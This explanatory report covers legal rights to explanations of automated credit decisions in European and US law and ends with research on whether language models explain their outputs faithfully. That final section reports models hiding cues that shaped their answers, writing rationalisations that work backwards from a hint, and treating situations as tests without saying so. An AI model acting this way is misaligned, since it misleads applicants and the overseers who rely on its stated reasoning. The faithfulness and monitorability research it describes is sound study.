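| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | The lender | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
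| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with significant effects that rest on a listed high-risk system's output | The deployer | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The refused applicant gains most from the directive because it applies even if a loan officer made the final decision, and it provides for a review. The directive works through national laws, so its effect will depend on how each country writes and enforces them.

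Credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed many duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 keeps its starting date of 2 August 2026. Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act* set that date as the general start and made no exception for Article 86. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, likewise advises that duties the amendments don't address keep their dates.

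Even so, people may not be able to use the right yet. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which is postponed. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle, because if a system was in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a bank that bought its scoring model in 2025 and never significantly changed its design would never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities don't get this indefinite exemption, but they have until August 2030 to comply. A court might read the articles more generously, since it would be strange to enact a right that has almost nothing to apply to until a later date.

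### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Banks often buy scores from a credit agency, which can leave an applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation. This happened to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, when a lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from the agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but called the factors and their weights trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

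In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that last argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to disclose information about its logic, and the bank would have to disclose information it generally didn't have.

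OQ had wanted an explanation, but the ruling mainly affected whether SCHUFA could lawfully produce the score. Once the score counted as a decision, Article 22 prohibited it unless an exception applied, and the German court had serious doubts about the national law that might have authorised it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. OQ could therefore challenge the use of SCHUFA's model without understanding how it worked.

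The ruling leaves a gap when a bank gives the agency's score only modest weight and a loan officer makes the final choice. The score is then probably not a decision, and the refusal isn't fully automated, so the applicant has no claim under the GDPR to the logic of either step. The Consumer Credit Directive does now give them such a claim against the lender.

### An explanation of the logic "actually applied"

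The leading case on what an explanation must contain arose when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. But the information the agency sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

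An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, and its decision became final. But when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the agency had already complied, although the agency had told her nothing more. A second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

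The second court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The CJEU reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if the process is complex.

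A complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that a court could instead accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank might tell its refused applicant that it used their income and debt ratio, and that it would have lent if the ratio had been 20 per cent instead of 25. A letter that mentioned only the debt ratio would probably fall short, because the applicant would not learn that the bank had also used their income.

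The judgment does not settle the dispute between Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanation. Banks may keep opaque models, and publishing a readable one doesn't by itself satisfy the law. But the organisation must explain what it "actually applied", so the explanation has to be faithful to the model. A LIME formula that only roughly imitates the bank's neural network may not meet that requirement, however clear the letter is.

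CK's case shows why fidelity needs checking, because the agency's account did not match the result it had sent the phone company. The CJEU held that if the two results did differ, the agency had to explain the difference. It did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a right to other people's scores. An organisation that relies on trade secrets or other people's privacy must hand the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

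### What happened in Austria afterwards

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body that represents credit agencies. It warned that a general description of scoring methods would probably not be enough. Answers had to address the individual case, and companies that withheld such answers could face fines.

In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling to a different complainant's case, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had denied making automated decisions and had claimed trade secrecy, but it never gave the court the supposedly secret material, despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain its logic. It emerged only during the proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores describing the complainant's credit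 as very good. The duty to explain had some effect here, but the decision came almost six and a half years after the complaint, which dated from December 2018.

In another case, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. As datenschutz notizen reports in *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. The supplier had relied on a score from the agency KSV1870. According to the privacy group noyb (2025), which brought the complaint, the authority found the scoring unlawful, barred KSV1870 from scoring the customer in this way again without consent, and told both companies to explain their decisions. To impose the ban under Article 22, the authority needed records of who did what and when, but it did not need to know how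 the score weighed the customer's data.

The clearest penalty for failing to explain an automated decision came in 2025, when Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about 492,000 euros. The company had automatically refused credit cards to customers with good credit, then failed to give them adequate reasons when they asked.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since narrowed the right. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. Companies like it could automatically stop customers with poor scores from paying by invoice or in instalments. A lower court held that the credit agency owed him an explanation because its clients generally relied on such scores. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling in June 2026. It held that the right applies only if there was an actual automated decision about the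 person and the score strongly influenced it. The lower court had not established whether there was such a decision.

This protects agencies from having to explain scores that never affected anyone. But a customer who doesn't see "pay by invoice" at the checkout may not know that a computer removed the option, and the evidence is in the shop's records. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them heavily, unless someone shows otherwise. This makes it easier for the customer to prove how much the score counted, but they may still have to show that the company made a decision.

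### The fine on Uber

The largest case so far concerned automated decisions and had little to do with explaining a model. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, which Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, describes as the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and had permanently closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended.

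The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits and had told drivers less about them than Article 13 requires. The authority's deputy chair told Xinhua that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (*Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling.

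An Uber driver needed to know that a computer had suspended the account, on what grounds, and whom to contact. Giving drivers this information did not require a post-hoc explanation, and a rule that closes accounts with low ratings is easy to understand without one. The authority could find a violation by examining how Uber made its decisions, without establishing whether the company's fraud detection was accurate.

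Drivers also needed a human rights group's help to get this far. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, and the Dutch regulator took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The administrative fine came in 2026 for conduct from 2018 to 2022, and it doesn't repay anyone's lost earnings. It does give other companies a reason to put a person in charge of such decisions, but that person may not catch many mistakes, because people in experiments often follow wrong advice from a model.

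The United Kingdom has moved away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed companies to make most significant decisions this way, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about the decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. A British driver who was suspended automatically could complain about getting no notice or having no way to contest the suspension, but would find it harder to object simply because no human had reviewed it beforehand. This makes information and explanation more important in British law.

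### When only the supplier can explain

The Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act both place the duty to explain on the organisation that uses a scoring system. A bank that builds its own model can rerun it to answer an applicant's question. If the bank buys scores instead, it may receive only a single number, so it can describe how it used the score but can't say why the score was low unless its supplier tells it.

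The AI Act deals with this by putting duties on the providers of AI systems too. Sovrano and colleagues describe three layers of duties. The provider of a high-risk system must document its design, logic and performance. It must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's limits, how to interpret its output and how people should oversee it. The deployer then explains the decision to the affected person. But the EU has postponed the providers' duties to December 2027. If Article 86 already covers a bank's system, the bank must explain its decisions more than a year before the provider has to supply the information it needs to do so.

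The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. This helps a company that builds a scoring system around another company's model, but it doesn't directly help the bank that buys the finished product. Until the other duties apply, the bank has to negotiate a contract that gives it reasons for the scores and access to test the system. A large bank can probably insist on these terms, but a small lender may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

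Houston's school district was a deployer without that access. It rated teachers partly by a score that estimated how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check them. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal court let its claim of unfair procedure go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Even the union's expert, who had more access than any teacher would, could not reproduce the scores.

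The teachers needed access to the data and the method so that somebody could repeat the calculation. A list of the features that had lowered a teacher's score would not have made that possible. The court reasoned that if a public body's use of secret scores is incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to end that use, so SAS did not necessarily have to reveal its secrets. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. This is a stronger remedy than CK's because it removes the score from the decision. But it rests on constitutional limits on public employers, so a private bank's customers could not use the same argument.

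### Reasons for refusing credit in America

In 1976, long before anyone used neural networks to assess loans, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

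Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system may pick as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. The lender may also use other methods that give similar results. SHAP requires the same choice of reference group, and in both cases the choice can change the answer. In the earlier example, the average applicant earned 40,000 euros and had a debt ratio of 20 per cent. Suppose those who only just got loans averaged 32,000 euros and 21 per cent.

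| Compared with | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 |

Income and debt count equally in the first comparison, but debt counts four times as much as income in the second. The letter could mention both features. But the choice of comparison group could determine which features it mentions when there are 23, because the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

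The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may cite "income" without saying whether the income was too low or too high. The answer is usually obvious, but it wasn't for the applicant in Cheon and colleagues' study who could have got a loan only by earning less. The duty is therefore better at showing people which facts to check for errors than at telling them what to change.

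In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on a sample form is not enough if that item isn't the real reason. The Bureau has since retreated from regulating through guidance, and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 alone. Such circulars only interpret the law, so lenders still have a duty to give reasons under the Act and Regulation B. But lenders no longer have a clear warning of how the Bureau will treat an opaque model, and the Bureau no longer seems keen to act on applicants' behalf when a lender uses one.

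California's privacy regulator has gone further than federal law. From January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace or largely replace human judgement in important decisions, including those about loans, housing and jobs, must tell people beforehand. They must also explain on request how the system processed a person's data and how its output affected the decision. People can usually opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. But businesses can withhold trade secrets, and California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many bank customers may gain little from the rules.

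### Matching explanation methods to legal duties

A bank that wants to comply still has to choose an explanation method. To help with that choice, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods against the AI Act's duties. They decided which properties each duty makes mandatory or desirable. They also checked whether each method works at the right level, since Article 86 concerns a single decision while a provider's documentation concerns the whole model. They then combined their ratings into a compliance score between 0 and 1.

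Some of the ratings point to a problem with the law as it stands. The CJEU's example of a sufficient explanation was a counterfactual, an account of what would have changed the result. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, is rated 5 out of 5 for naming only features that matter, but 1 for stability, because small changes in a case or a new random starting point can produce a different explanation. LIME also gets 1 for stability, and SHAP gets 4. Unstable counterfactuals can still be true, but the instability gives a bank more true explanations to choose from.

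Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance. One reason is that the same method can describe one model well and another badly. Another is that Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision. No method can work that out from the model, because it depends on facts that only the bank knows, such as whether its officers ever overrule the model's score.

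Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues compared explanation methods with a wider range of European and German law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024). Besides data protection, they considered product safety and liability, and company directors' duty to check that advice is plausible. They found that each area of law requires explanations to have different properties, and that existing methods don't fully meet any area's requirements, mainly because it is hard to establish how faithful an explanation is and how much confidence it deserves.

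European regulators are better able than applicants to deal with that problem, because Article 58 of the GDPR entitles them to all the information they need for their work. That should let them check a bank's letter against the model that produced the refusal.

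## Can language models explain their own outputs?

A regulator can check a bank's refusal letter against the model that made the decision, but a language model may have written the letter and even made the decision. The reasons a language model gives are more output from the same network, though they seem to meet the explainability requirement because they come in fluent prose, without a second method such as SHAP. A network trained to produce plausible text will tend to produce a plausible reason, whether or not that reason had anything to do with the decision.

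Many language models also write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set conditions that these steps must meet to explain an output faithfully. Suppose a language model refuses the loan applicant after writing that a debt ratio of 25 per cent is too high for someone who earns 30,000 euros. The steps must affect the answer, so replacing one with its opposite should change it. The refusal must depend on the steps rather than on something else, such as the applicant's name, and the steps must include every critical cause.

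Barez and colleagues also want the reasoning to be sound, though they apply this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly. This condition fits awkwardly with the others, because a bank would most want a faithful report when the model's reasoning is bad.

### Planting a cue

To test whether a model's stated reasons leave out something that influenced its answer, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a cue that favours a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the cue, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a version in which the cue is the user suggesting an answer but admitting to being unsure.

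A bank could do the same with a language model that screens applications. Suppose the bank adds a note to 200 files saying that the branch manager has doubts about the applicant, and 40 approvals become refusals. If the model's reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. The bank should also run the original files twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and some of the 40 decisions might have changed without the note.

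Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter, then gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 new questions. The models often picked that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models gave detailed explanations for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

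Those models reasoned in writing only when prompted to. Developers have since trained models to do it routinely, and Chen and colleagues tested two of these with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports the rate from the same study as well under 20 per cent. The 25 and 39 per cent figures are averages, and the rates in individual settings were often below 20 per cent.

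Both models are now old. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 more recent open models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading cue influenced a model's answer. It separates the models' working text, which users often don't see, from their answers.

| Where the model mentioned the cue | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the working text | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
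| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The working text was therefore far more informative than Chen's results suggest, although the models and cues differ too much for a direct comparison. But an applicant who saw only the answer would have learned of the cue in about a third of cases. If a bank keeps the working text but shows customers only the answer, its auditors get much better evidence than its customers do.

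These tests show that an explanation left out a cause, not that the causes it gave were false. If the applicant's debts and the manager's note both contributed to a refusal, a letter that mentioned only the debts would be true but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava warn that such tests can overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is, and Barez and colleagues accept this. People's explanations leave things out too, but this letter would leave out the cause that the applicant would want to dispute.

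Training can make models mention cues more often. *CRoS* (2026) gives an example in which seven models, trained in different ways, all answered a number sequence problem correctly, then switched to the wrong answer given in a cue. Most made up a justification, but two mentioned the cue. Their answers were still wrong, but a reader would have known why to distrust them.

Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without noting the correction, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the written steps. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer.

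### When written steps do some of the work

A language model's written reasoning can contribute to its answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can store intermediate results in the text and use them later. To test whether it does, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes that whether the model uses its written reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise reports earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models may keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

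This is a problem for lending. A model may be unable to do a long multiplication without written steps, but it can produce "approve" or "refuse" straight after reading an applicant's file. The written reasons for a refusal may therefore have little influence on the decision, though nobody seems to have measured this for real lenders.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used a set of 13 evaluations and found that models that reasoned for longer gave more evidence of why they behaved as they did. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to check, but it used more computing power, which a bank could decide to accept. OpenAI also asked models afterwards whether they had used a cue. Their answers were less informative than the reasoning behind them, so an applicant who writes back to ask whether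 their postcode counted would get the less informative part.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a more recent OpenAI paper, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect more intelligent models to be harder to check through their written reasoning. They found that models that predict text better before further training can also solve more problems without writing out any steps. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can also increase a model's control over what its reasoning reveals. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies.

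Developers may be able to counteract some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This training improved checking in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less useful. But text can be informative about a decision without giving its cause. For example, the sentence "this applicant should be refused" predicts a refusal but doesn't explain it. Bakker and Anwar also report that the training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what an applicant needs.

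### Reading the network's internal activity

Another approach is to examine the calculations inside the model instead of what it writes. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified patterns of internal activity and mapped how these influenced one another. Some patterns estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others worked out the last digit. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

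The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately. Its training text contained many descriptions by people who carry the one, but nothing about how its own network adds. The method it described also gives correct answers, so nobody could have found the mismatch by reading the description. A loan refusal letter written by a model could have the same fault if the model had learned which reasons banks give from other lenders' letters.

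Tracing can also reveal a rationalisation as it happens. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value that would produce that answer.

Such traces take a lot of work, so Anthropic has looked for quicker methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions contained signs that the model treated some situations as tests without stating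 this in its output. The descriptions can also include traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation.

A bank might use this to find out whether a language model had inferred an applicant's sex from the file. The bank would still have to show that the inference affected the decision, for instance by changing the details that suggested the applicant's sex and rerunning the model. The descriptions are a kind of post-hoc explanation, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings using independent methods.

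Some leading teams no longer treat fully explaining a network as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced this change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic in December, in favour of safety work that should produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

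In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata is more hopeful, proposing as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, understanding most neurons separately would not by itself explain why a model refused a particular applicant. *Would this change your answer?* also gives reason for caution, since it found that tools for reading internal activity did not improve explanations of how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, behaved.

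### What a bank may claim in its letter

How much a bank can truthfully claim depends on what made the decision and where the reasons came from. In the first two rows below, the bank uses its original loan formula to refuse the applicant and a language model only to write the letter. In the last row, it uses the language model for both.

| Source of the reasons | What the bank may claim | How an ombudsman could check |
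|---|---|---|
| A program computes them from the formula, and the language model puts them into words | The applicant's income and debts produced the refusal, and a debt ratio of 20 per cent would have reversed it | Recalculate the score and compare the letter with the result |
| The language model reads the formula and the application and works them out | The same, but only after somebody has checked the letter | Compare every reason with the formula |
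| The language model decides and states its own reasons | These are the reasons the model gave, and tests support those the bank has checked | Rerun the model many times with the cited facts changed |

Computing the reasons first, as Arunkumar recommends, is clearly better wherever there is a rule to compute them from. In Arunkumar's tests, language models were given the rules, and 74 to 97 per cent of their explanations, depending on the model, gave a reason the rules had produced. Many of those reasons still led to advice that would fail. A language model can still make the computed reasons easier to read, as long as a person or program checks that it hasn't added or dropped any.

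If the language model made the decision, the bank has no formula to consult. It can't truthfully write "we refused you because of your debts" just because the model generated that explanation. European law requires the organisation to explain the procedure it actually applied, and a plausible explanation from the model doesn't establish what that procedure was. But the bank can test the explanation by changing the facts presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly, as *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes.

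Suppose the model refuses the application in 45 of 50 runs when the debt ratio is 25 per cent, but in only 5 of 50 when it is 20 per cent. The bank can then say that the debt ratio made a large difference, but it can't rule out that other factors did too.

To look for other causes, the bank could use the method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covers hiring, university admissions and 2,500 artificial loan applications. The method changes one fact at a time to find those that affect decisions but don't appear in the written reasoning. For example, changing the applicant's first language might turn 60 approvals into refusals and 20 refusals into approvals. If language made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. The method corrects for the number of facts tested, but it can only identify facts that a person or program suggested testing.

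### Judging the reasons on their merits

Some people would say that the bank doesn't need to know what caused the output. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how its author found it, and an ombudsman could likewise ask whether a letter's reasons are good. This treats the letter as a justification, in the sense Babic and colleagues prefer, rather than a report of what caused the output. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) gives this view some support by arguing that a model that imitates people's step-by-step reasoning is really reasoning and can produce new information. If so, the letter contains an argument that people can assess like any other.

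The comparison with proofs works when the stated reasons are sufficient to justify the decision. If a letter refusing a family American public housing correctly says that their assets are over the limit, the refusal is right under the rules, whatever happened inside the model that wrote the letter.

Most lending decisions leave more room for choice. Suppose two applicants both earn 30,000 euros and have a debt ratio of 25 per cent, and a language model approves one and refuses the other. It could cite debts in the refusal letter and a steady income in the approval. An ombudsman might find each letter reasonable, even if the model had based its decisions on the applicants' names. A fluent model can give a respectable reason for almost any borderline decision, so a good reason is only weak evidence that the decision was fair.

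As with other opaque models, a bank can reduce this risk by applying its stated reasons consistently in every case. But if it can write those reasons down as rules, it could use the rules to make the decision and the language model only to write the letter.
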